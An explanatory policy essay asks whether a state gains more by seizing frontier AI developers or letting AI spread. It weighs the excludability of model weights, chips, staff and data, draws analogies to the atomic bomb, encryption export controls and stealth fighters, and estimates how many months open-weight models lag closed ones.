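# Excludability of AI advantage: judging whether a state gains more by seizing AI or by letting it spread

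## What excludability means and which parts of an AI lead have it

In economics, a good is excludable when its holder can keep other people from using it. A homeowner can lock a door, but a town cannot reserve the light of a street lamp for the residents who paid for it. The idea matters in AI policy because a number of people in Washington and Silicon Valley expect governments to take control of the frontier developers, the handful of companies that build models at or near the best available capability. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The comparison with the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb works only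 if a state can keep an AI lead to itself, as the United States did with the bomb in 1945.

If an AI lead lies in a few secret models, a state may be able to keep it from others, and taking control looks attractive. If the lead lies mostly in how millions of firms use the technology, a state that took over the developers would acquire rather little, and might gain more by letting them sell as widely as they can. To judge which description fits, a state has to know what the lead consists of, because its parts differ a good deal in who can hold them and who can take them.

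### Rival goods and excludable goods

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) distinguishes rivalry from excludability. A good is rival if its use by one person or firm prevents its use by another, and excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability depends on both technology and law. A seat is rival because two people cannot sit in it at once, whatever the law says. A computer program that anyone could otherwise copy becomes excludable when a law forbids copying or the seller encrypts it.

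Goods can be rival or nonrival, and excludable or not, and all four combinations exist. *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (1990), a companion paper by Romer, gives everyday examples. A car is rival and excludable. A parking space at a shopping centre is rival, but enforcing a claim to it costs more than it is worth. Software is nonrival, and copyright or copy protection makes it excludable. The basic physics behind the transistor is neither rival nor excludable. The paper also gives an intermediate case, the right to swim laps in a pool. The gate keeps non-members out, and a second swimmer costs the owner almost nothing, but at some point the lanes fill up. A subscription to an AI chatbot is similar, because the provider can refuse a login and one more user hardly matters until the machines run out of capacity.

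The same paper opens with thefts of trade secrets. Two former Du Pont employees demanded $10 million for not revealing how the company made Lycra, and another firm used stolen drawings and formulas to copy General Electric's turbine blades, a design in which General Electric said it had invested more than $200 million. Both companies could still use their secrets. Such a theft takes away the owner's power to keep others from using the secret, and the same would be true of a stolen AI model.

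Romer concluded that technology is a "nonrival, partially excludable good". Companies pay for research, so they must be able to keep some of the benefit, and yet designs leak, so they cannot keep all of it. He drew out the economic consequence with a disk-drive maker. Suppose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a drive, and one factory with 100 workers then produces 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output, and nobody has to design the drive again. Write A for the nonrival inputs, X for the rival ones and F(A, X) for output:

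F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

If the company also doubles its design hours and so gets a better drive, output more than doubles. In his example it triples.

For an AI company, A is the trained model and the methods behind it, and X is the chips, electricity and staff that serve customers. The company pays for training once, and twice the chips can serve twice the users, so it has a strong reason to sell widely. Someone who steals A avoids the whole cost of training but still has to obtain X.

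### Three questions about control

When people ask whether an AI lead is excludable, they may have any of three things in mind:

1. Can the firm keep customers and competitors out?
2. Can the state take the thing from the firm and still make it work? (If so, the thing is seizable.)
3. Can the state then keep foreign rivals out?

A company that can exclude one group can't necessarily exclude another. Companies keep others out with logins, prices, contracts and lawsuits, but a foreign intelligence service ignores all of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long study of how governments might regulate AI through its hardware, notes that intellectual property rights, contracts and criminal law protect information in general only imperfectly, "especially across jurisdictional borders". A thriving subscription business therefore proves that a company can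 exclude people who obey the law, but not that it can exclude spies.

A government can use a nonrival good such as an AI model without taking it over, because it can buy access or ask for a copy while the company goes on using the original. For the nonrival parts of a lead, control adds only the power to decide who else may use them. Any case for seizure therefore depends mostly on the third question, about foreign rivals. If the state cannot keep rivals out, it has carried out a takeover to get something it could have bought.

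A rival can get AI by copying a system or by building its own, and guarding a system prevents only copying. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance roughly every eight months, so a determined state "can always build last year's model". A foreign developer may also give its model away. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model, and The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026) reported that anyone could download, adapt and run it. The US government could not have prevented this by taking over an American company. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that American export controls on chips constrained Chinese developers without stopping them, while no comparable control limits the spread of their open-weight models.

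A state can therefore hope to keep only its lead time, the number of months before a follower reaches the same capability. Supporters of seizure can accept this if those months are worth enough.

### The parts of an AI lead

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are nonrival, stored in files, and sufficient to run the model on suitable hardware. A company that keeps the files on its own servers and sells only the model's answers excludes others fairly well, though not completely, because a competitor can copy part of the model's ability by training its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale, and that the claims remain contested. A state could seize weights more easily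 than any other part of the lead, since taking them means copying files. Once the owner publishes the weights, it permanently loses the ability to exclude others from using them.

Training methods are what a laboratory knows about preparing data, choosing a design and rescuing a run that goes wrong. Some of this knowledge is in code and documents, which can be copied as easily as weights. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people and teams have but don't write down. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates the excludability of computing power as high, that of data, talent and trained models as medium, and that of algorithms as low. Once an algorithm is published, nobody can take it back. A state could seize the documents quickly, but it would get the tacit knowledge only if the people who have it came too and kept working.

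Chips and power are easier to withhold than a file. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can run anything on it, and its owner can disconnect it or remove an intruder once he is discovered. A state can take over a data centre on its own soil and run it, but it depends on foreign companies for the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Seizing American laboratories would not give Washington control of either company, so it has to influence them through export controls and diplomacy.

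Romer treated a person's skills, such as the ability to add, as rival. Someone who can add cannot be in two places at once, and teaching a second person takes as much work as teaching the first. Staff are therefore scarce in a way that weights are not. Companies use pay and contracts to keep them, with imperfect success. A state can vet researchers, restrict their travel and put their work under guard, but it cannot own them. In a free country they can resign, and what they would do after a takeover is an empirical question.

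User data is the record of what customers asked, which answers they corrected and what satisfied them. It can be copied like any file, but competitors never see it. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, describes it as a by-product of serving customers that others cannot buy or easily replicate. He also says it is an open question how long this advantage will last, because distillation may recover much of the data's value. A state that seized a company would get its existing data, but new data would arrive only as long as customers stayed. Large Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Tencent have comparable data, so guarding American firms' data would not leave China without any.

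People most often overlook the part of an AI lead that comes from using AI inside firms. Suppose an insurer has connected its claims records to a model, rewritten its procedures and trained its clerks to check the output. The data, staff, software and procedures that let it profit from the technology are its complementary assets. Another insurer can do the same without taking anything from the first, apart from some competition for chips and skilled staff. The first insurer can still keep its own records and procedures private. A state would have nothing to carry off, so it would have to run the insurer, and then the hospitals, banks and factories that had made similar changes.

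| Part of the lead | Rival? | Can the firm exclude others? | Can the state seize it? | Can the state then keep foreign rivals out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Yes, until it publishes them; distillation weakens this | Yes, by copying | Only while the files stay secret and no rival trains an equal |
| Training methods | No | Weakly | The documents, yes; tacit knowledge only with the staff | Weakly |
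| Chips and power | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its borders | In part, through export controls |
| Staff | Yes | In part, with pay and contracts | No, though it can direct and restrict them | In part, with vetting and travel rules |
| User data | No | Mostly | The archive, yes; new data only while customers stay | From the archive, yes; rivals collect their own |
| Use inside firms | Barely | Each firm can guard its own procedures | No | No, but foreign firms must do the same work themselves |

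Of the six parts of an AI lead, only chips are rival, firmly excludable and easy to seize, and even then a state can seize only those inside its borders. Weights are easy to copy, so a state can easily seize them but can also easily lose exclusive control of them.

### A worked example: the file and the machines

Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.6, makes the difference between weights and chips concrete. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* gives it 1 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), of which about 32 billion are active for each token, a word or piece of a word. The storage a model needs follows from a short formula:

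size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

One trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, a common precision. Moonshot AI uses a 4-bit format, which cuts this to about 500 gigabytes, though the actual files are somewhat larger because they hold other material too. A portable disk can hold them, and transferring 500 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over an hour.

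Running the model for a few people takes one powerful server. *Kimi K2.6*, a technical review by the cloud vendor ThakiCloud, estimates that this requires about eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Together they hold 640 gigabytes, enough for the weights and about 140 gigabytes of working space. Each token uses only about 3 per cent of the model, but the whole model has to be in memory because the next token may use a different part.

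Now suppose that a million people use the model at the same moment and that one server can answer 100 of them at once. The figure of 100 is an assumption. The service then needs 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, so 80,000 chips would cost roughly $2.4 to $4 billion and draw 104 to 144 megawatts. If each server could answer 1,000 people, the service would need 8,000 chips, costing $240 to $400 million. Chip types and prices vary, so these figures give only the order of magnitude. The weights are the same 500-gigabyte file however many people use the model.

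Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is a test case for this. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud vendor, gives the download as 1.56 terabytes and says that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run it. Notebookcheck, a hardware news site, suggested a single server with 1,440 gigabytes of chip memory, which is too little to hold even the weights. Moonshot had the weights before anyone else, yet Taboga reports that it had to pause new subscriptions within days of the launch because it lacked serving capacity.

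A thief can do harm with stolen weights even without a fleet of data centres. An intelligence agency that wants to find flaws in an enemy's software may need only a few hundred copies of a model. How much a thief gains depends on how many copies each dangerous or valuable use needs.

### The two arguments

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the case for state control in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a forecast: some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He does not insist on nationalization in the literal sense of state ownership or direct command. The arrangement he finds likelier resembles the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which others would call "soft" nationalization, growing state control without ownership. Put as a claim about what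 a state gains, and in its strongest form, the seizure argument has these steps:

1. The most capable AI models will give whoever controls them an advantage so large that a lead of months can decide a conflict.
2. That advantage lies in a few things in a few places: the weights, the training methods, and the chips that run them. **(Point of division.)**
3. Private companies cannot protect these from a hostile intelligence service, and a state can.
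4. A state can take control and keep the models working and improving.
5. Therefore a state gains more by taking control than by leaving the lead with industry.

The argument depends heavily on its claim about security, because if that claim is true, the choice is between a lead guarded by the state and no lead at all. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls American frontier laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios (2024), summarizing *Situational Awareness*, quoted Aschenbrenner's forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Outsiders have trouble checking either claim because thieves and victims both have little reason to disclose thefts.

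The diffusion argument, where diffusion means the spread of a technology into ordinary use by firms, agencies and households, goes like this:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology. Like electricity or the computer, it improves many industries and needs changes in each of them to pay off.
2. The advantage therefore lies mostly in use, in the complementary assets of millions of firms and agencies. A model is one input among several. **(Point of division.)**
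3. Models of similar ability reach other countries fairly soon, whether or not a state guards its own.
4. State control narrows access and weakens competition and investment, and so slows use.
5. Therefore a state gains more by letting industry spread the technology than by taking control.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases his theory of how great powers rise on the idea in the second step. Supporters of the theory can accept that AI matters to armies. Electricity matters to every army too, and governments buy most of it like any other customer while guarding the weapons that use it. On this view, a state could keep its military applications of AI secret and leave the models alone.

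The two sides could agree on most points, but where the advantage lies is harder to settle. Someone who favours diffusion can accept that the laboratories leak badly and still oppose seizure, because what leaks is only a small part of the lead. Someone who favours seizure can accept that civilian use will be worth more over the decades, as Aschenbrenner does. He expects private companies to pursue civilian uses once the dangerous early period has passed, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. If the advantage lies in weights, methods and chips, a state can at least try to hold it, but seizing the laboratories would not secure an advantage that lies in the working habits of a million firms.

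Settling that point in favour of concentration would not be enough to justify seizure. The months of lead would have to make a difference, the state would have to guard the lead better than the company did, and the laboratory would have to survive the takeover. The answer can also differ between parts in the table. A government might restrict chips, help companies guard their weights and not interfere with sales to businesses.

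Anyone judging a particular AI lead can take the questions in this order:

1. Is the technology more like the atomic bomb or more like encryption, as far as a state's power to keep it is concerned?
2. How many months does a lead in model weights last?
3. By which routes does the lead leak, and what would it cost to close each one?
4. What is the lead worth to a state that keeps it secret?
5. What is it worth when firms across the economy use the technology?
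6. Does that use make the lead last longer, or do followers catch up there too?
7. How much of a laboratory's lead survives when the state takes it over?
8. What have the United States and China actually done so far?
9. Given the answers, which parts of the lead should a state hold, and which should it let spread?

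## What atomic weapons and encryption show about keeping a technology

Supporters of state control often cite the atomic bomb, while their opponents can cite encryption, which the US government also tried and failed to keep to itself. The stealth fighter doesn't clearly support either side, because a private company builds it but rivals have still had great trouble copying it.

### The atomic bomb

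A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope 235. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a country has to build large plants to produce either material. In 1945 the United States had such plants at two main sites, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Fissile material is also rival, since the same plutonium cannot be in two bombs at once. Whoever owned the plants and the material controlled the bomb, even if other people knew how it worked.

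The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Nobody else could make or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority. Uranium ore could stay in private hands, but once it was mined, nobody could transfer or export more than trivial amounts without a licence. The Commission could distribute fissionable material for research and medicine in quantities too small for a weapon, and it could hire private contractors to run its plants under frequent inspection.

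Congress also restricted knowledge. "Restricted data" meant all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, except what the Commission decided it could safely release. The rule applied even if nobody had stamped a document, so people later called such data "born classified". Anyone who passed it on to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if a jury recommended it. Congress barred exchanges of information with other nations, even on industrial uses, until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Britain, whose scientists had taken part in the wartime project, built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

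By 1946 the most important knowledge had already leaked. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in detail. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy, and it was tested on 29 August 1949, about 49 months after the first American test. Soviet engineers spent much of that time finding uranium, building a reactor to make plutonium (the first one started up in June 1948) and extracting the plutonium from the spent fuel, work that spies could not do for them. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved them a year or two.

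The scarcity of the material therefore gave the United States a lead of about four years over its strongest rival, and secrecy gave it rather less. The barrier has held much longer against weaker countries, and only nine states have nuclear weapons eight decades after the first test. The Soviet Union is the more relevant comparison for AI, because the rival that worries Washington is China, which has money, engineers and strong AI companies of its own.

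The 1946 law is also a poor precedent for taking over an industry. The government had paid for the plants during the war, and Congress mostly transferred property from the Army's wartime organisation to the Commission. Private owners lost certain patents and any fissionable material they held, but they were compensated. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, developed in the private sector with little state involvement. A state that took control of a frontier developer would be taking a working business from its investors and customers, which the government did not have to do in 1946.

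Eight years later Congress let private companies into nuclear power. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* they could build and own reactors with a licence, while the government kept ownership of the fuel and distributed it to them. In 1964 Congress gave up that ownership, though a note in the U.S. Code preserves the government's authority to regulate the material and control its export. But the 1954 act did not substantially change the provisions on making and holding weapons, according to The President and the Bomb, in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

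Officials could separate nuclear power from nuclear weapons because the two uses need different material. Fuel for most power stations contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a weapon normally needs around 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the difference. Spent fuel contains plutonium, so the separation was never perfect, but a power company could not turn its fresh fuel into a bomb without an enrichment plant.

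### Public encryption

With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other safely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, then at Stanford University, published a way for strangers to agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap. A toy version takes four steps:

1. Both people use the public numbers 23 and 5.
2. Alice picks a secret number, 7, and sends the remainder from dividing 5⁷ by 23, which is 17.
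3. Bob picks 3 and sends the remainder from dividing 5³ by 23, which is 10.
4. Alice raises Bob's 10 to the power 7, Bob raises Alice's 17 to the power 3, and each takes the remainder on dividing by 23. Both get 14, which is their key.

An eavesdropper sees the numbers 23, 5, 17 and 10. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody has found a practical way to compute the key from them on an ordinary computer. A programmer could turn the published method into software without buying any special material, and a reader abroad could do it as easily as one in California.

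Diffie and Landau (2002) write that government officials sought "born classified" control over cryptography, like that in atomic energy, and they call the effort "a dramatic failure". Diffie was a party to the dispute, but other accounts support his version of the main events. The National Academies recount in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, warned an engineering society that a talk by the Stanford researchers might break export law. The university's lawyers reviewed the matter and the talk went ahead. The NSA also had a secrecy order placed on a Wisconsin professor's patent application. It hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints on research, but the committee proposed only voluntary review.

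Secrecy inside a government had failed to keep encryption technology exclusive even earlier. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974 and told nobody outside. Diffie and Hellman found it independently in 1976, after which GCHQ's secret was worth very little, even though it had never leaked.

Officials had more success with products. Until 1983 the government kept all cryptography products on the munitions list of military goods that need a State Department licence for export. It relaxed the rules in stages, though critics cited by the National Academies said it moved more slowly than the market. By the early 1990s companies could easily export software with 40-bit keys, but stronger versions usually needed a licence. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a machine that could try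 every 56-bit key in nine days could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. The rule therefore let American firms export encryption that an intelligence service could break.

US export controls on encryption constrained law-abiding firms but did little to stop anyone else. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP, and copies spread over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. Volunteers later took the program's source code out of the country as printed books, which the rules allowed, and scanned it back into computers in Europe. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to post his own code online, sued on free-speech grounds, and an appeals court ruled for him in May 1999. A paper published by the training body GIAC reports that many people saw the ruling as the beginning of the end for the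 controls.

Commercial pressure was probably more important than the lawsuits. Shops and banks needed strong encryption to do business online, and American software companies wanted the freedom to sell it abroad. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes a sustained campaign by industry groups, privacy advocates and technologists from across the political spectrum. The government first offered easier exports for products with "key recovery", which would have let officials obtain a spare key. It retreated from that in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most users after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The final rules came out on 14 January 2000. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that industry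 saw them as a victory.

The government kept three controls on encryption exports, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*: a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. Export controls had also slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products for much of two decades, which made foreign messages easier to read. An intelligence officer could reasonably call that a success, although American users also had weaker protection during that time.

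Openness later helped the state directly. In 2000, after a public competition, the US government chose a cipher by two Belgian cryptographers as its new encryption standard, and in 2003 the NSA approved it for top-secret information. Although the cipher was public and foreign, the government could use it safely because its security depended on keeping the key secret rather than on controlling the method.

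### Stealth fighters

The F-22, an American stealth fighter, entered service in 2005. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, has always been a private company, but Washington kept the aircraft from others by being the only customer, classifying the technology and banning exports even to allies. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, report that Chinese hackers still got into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and reached some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117, an earlier stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. Between 2010 and 2015 it spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine.

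China commissioned a stealth fighter, the J-20, in 2017. According to Gilli and Gilli, it was then easier to detect than the F-22 and flew with weaker, stopgap engines. Its intended engine had exploded in a ground test in 2015. Copying had not made the J-20 especially cheap either. It cost an estimated $100 million to $120 million, against about $143 million for an F-22. Gilli and Gilli call this a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, though the prices they quote imply 16 to 30 per cent.

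To see whether copying had always been so hard, they looked at the Dreadnought, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete in 1906. Germany had little experience of building advanced warships, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design, but it matched the ship in three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets' gunnery was about equally accurate, with 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hitting.

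They explain the difference by two things an imitator needs. The first is "absorptive capacity", meaning the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and accumulated knowledge to use what it learns. The second is access to the innovator's know-how, which is mostly tacit in modern weapons. In 1906 German industry could adapt its steel and chemical works to warships. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later American fighter, so no single defector could pass on more than a fraction of what they knew.

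Americans have had the same trouble with their own designs. A 2017 Air Force inquiry put the cost of restarting F-22 production, which had stopped only six years earlier, at $10 billion. Officials who needed more of a classified warhead material called Fogbank, last made in the 1980s, found few records and hardly any of the original staff. Relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

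Gilli and Gilli say less about the role of law. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objected that export controls, intellectual property law and the arms trade also shape who gets a weapon. Gilli and Gilli's own example of Soviet submarines supports this. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made quiet propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to copy them. In the early 1980s it bought suitable machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Toshiba, in breach of Western export rules. The propellers' complexity had stopped the Soviets from copying them only as long as the controls on machine tools held.

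Since 2019 China has closed much of the gap. IISS, in its *Asia-Pacific Regional Security Assessment* (2024), judged that Chinese combat aircraft still trailed American ones, but by far less than two decades earlier. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, cites an estimate of about 500 J-20s delivered by the middle of 2026, against 185 F-22s, though the United States also flies hundreds of F-35s. *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines*, published by 19FortyFive, reports that the engine designed for the J-20 is now reaching service but has yet to prove reliable. Gilli and Gilli had argued that China could not catch up quickly or cheaply, not that it would fail. They were right that it would take a long time, since the J-20 entered service 12 years after the F-22 and took about nine more years to get the engine designed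 for it.

### Model weights beside the three cases

| | Atomic bomb | Public encryption | Stealth fighter | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does a rival need besides the information? | Uranium, reactors or enrichment plants | An ordinary computer | Factories, test facilities and thousands of experienced engineers | Suitable chips and power |
| What does a thief get? | A design | A working method | Designs or wreckage | The finished product |
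| Can a rival get there alone? | Yes, in years | Yes, and quickly | Yes, in a decade or two | Yes, as several developers have |
| Who buys it lawfully? | One government | Almost everyone | Governments | Firms, agencies and households |
| How did the US try to keep it? | Ownership and secrecy | Export licences | Secrecy, contracts and export bans | Still undecided |

The comparison between AI and atomic weapons is strongest on the number of sites and the cost. A handful of companies train the most capable American models in a limited number of data centres, so the state would know which sites to seize. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* collects estimates that training cost about $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. There is also a security argument. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the research organisation RAND for the view that companies may need government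 help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

High costs protect a lead less well than scarce uranium did. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a training cost of under $6 million for a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best at the time. That figure leaves out earlier research and buying chips, so the true cost was much higher. But companies all over the world can buy chips, whereas few countries could buy a plutonium reactor in 1946. A country that cannot buy the best chips can use more of the next best.

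The comparison with AI fails most clearly on theft. China's hackers reached roughly a hundred times as much data as the 500-gigabyte file that holds Kimi K2.6, yet China still took years to produce an inferior aircraft. Fuchs gave Moscow a bomb design, but Moscow still had to obtain the plutonium. Someone who copies a model's weights and has the chips to run them has a working model within hours, without needing to understand how it was trained, and can make as many more copies as he likes.

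Training methods are more like fighter engines, because much of the skill in training a model is tacit. Stolen weights would not by themselves teach a thief to build the next model, so he would have to steal again every time the leader improved. By Gilli and Gilli's reasoning, though, this protects a lead well only against countries with low absorptive capacity. Moonshot and DeepSeek have already trained strong models, and their engineers would know how to use stolen training notes.

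Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent of fissile material. They are also rival and come from very few factories. A government could in principle copy the Commission's practice of issuing material in amounts too small for a weapon, by capping how many chips any foreign buyer can get. A cap on chips would be harder to enforce, because ordinary companies have good reasons to want thousands of them and customers can rent them from a data centre abroad.

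A state also finds it harder to keep a technology to itself when civilians buy it. The government's monopoly on reactors before 1954 took no existing business from power companies. Encryption had a market of banks, shops and software firms, which fought the controls until the government gave way. AI models have an even wider market, so a state that kept the best ones for itself would face objections from those customers, and the developers would lose the sales that help pay for the next model.

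Congress could open civil nuclear power in 1954 because reactor fuel and bomb material are physically different. But an AI model that helps a bank find flaws in its software can also help an attacker find them, and no one can dilute a model the way they can dilute uranium. Regulators would have to distinguish between customers instead, as they did with strong encryption after 2000, when sales to foreign armies still needed a licence and sales to most foreign companies did not. A developer can do this while it keeps the model's weights on its own servers, at least with customers who are honest about who they are, but not after it publishes the weights.

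## Measuring how long a lead in model weights lasts

A thief with the right chips can run a stolen model within hours, but most followers train their own. Researchers can estimate how many months these followers are behind the leader, usually by comparing closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Counting the months

The calculation has three steps:

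1. Take the follower's score on some test and the date of its release, D.
2. Find the earliest date, T, on which a leader's model reached that score or a higher one.
3. Subtract. The lag is D − T.

The measured length of a lead depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects test results, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is set so that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 150 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, has 130. Epoch AI scores only models with results from at least four benchmarks.

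Applying the three steps to five Chinese open-weight models, with the scores that Epoch AI had on 1 September 2026, gives these lags:

| Follower | Released | Score | First closed model to reach that score | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 | o1 (OpenAI), 142.7 | 17 Dec 2024 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 153.1 | 18 Nov 2025 | 5.0 |
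| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 (OpenAI), 150.0 | 7 Aug 2025 | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 Jun 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 153.1 | 18 Nov 2025 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), 158.6 | 5 Mar 2026 | 4.4 |

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July but published the weights only later that month, so the lag for anyone who wanted the weights was closer to five months.

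The lags run from five weeks to more than eight months, and part of that spread is noise. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out four days after Kimi K2.6 and scored less than two points lower, yet its lag is three and a half months longer. This is because the leaders' best score rises in steps, and V4-Pro scored just below the level GPT-5 had reached. Epoch's margins of error for the two Chinese models overlap, so the scores don't establish which is better. A single pair of models is therefore weak evidence of how long a lead lasts.

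Epoch AI deals with this by averaging the lag over many days. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available, found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better, and counted the days since. To test significance, it repeatedly resampled its own benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model scored higher than an earlier leader in at least 5 per cent of these reruns, Epoch treated it as having caught up.

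The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier study by Epoch AI covering January 2023 to October 2025. The average gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall was 8 points in 2026 (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), compared with about 7 in the earlier study, so the longer lag does not prove that the followers are falling further behind.

The 5 per cent rule favours followers. When Epoch instead required the follower's best estimate to exceed the earlier leader's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

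A conversion from months to points shows which figure to use. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier estimate by Epoch AI put it at about 15 a year since April 2024. So:

gap in points = points per year × lag in months ÷ 12

A lag of four months then corresponds to between 4.7 and 5.0 points, and a lag of seven months to between 8.2 and 8.8. Epoch measured a gap of 8 points, which at this pace means six or seven months. This is compatible with the four-month lag, because under the generous rule a follower counts as caught up while it is probably still a few points behind. After roughly four months, a tester can no longer be confident that the old leader was better. Six months is a better starting estimate of when a rival has the same ability.

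The lag also depends on how fast the leaders improve. Before April 2024, the top score rose by only about 8 points a year. A follower that always stayed 7 points behind would have lagged by ten and a half months at that pace and by five and a half at 15 points a year. A shrinking lag can therefore mean that the leaders have sped up, so the gap in points is worth checking before concluding that a lead is shrinking.

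### Lags on particular skills

An average over 50 benchmarks can hide large differences between skills, and a state cares about some skills much more than others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models and estimates that they lag the frontier by four to seven months.

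One AISI test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. The other test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

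V4-Pro did worse on the network than the headline range suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for cyber attacks even when it was new, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best models on this test. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

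AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so open-weight models have narrowed the gap on its tests. AISI warns that its results cover only cyber skills and cannot be generalized beyond them. It adds that they do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

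Later estimates are near the long end of AISI's range. In an entry from 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index, where it was then the best open-weight model. A September 2026 entry gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture being assembled. The tasks differ from AISI's, so the results are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that three or four months is too short an estimate for these skills.

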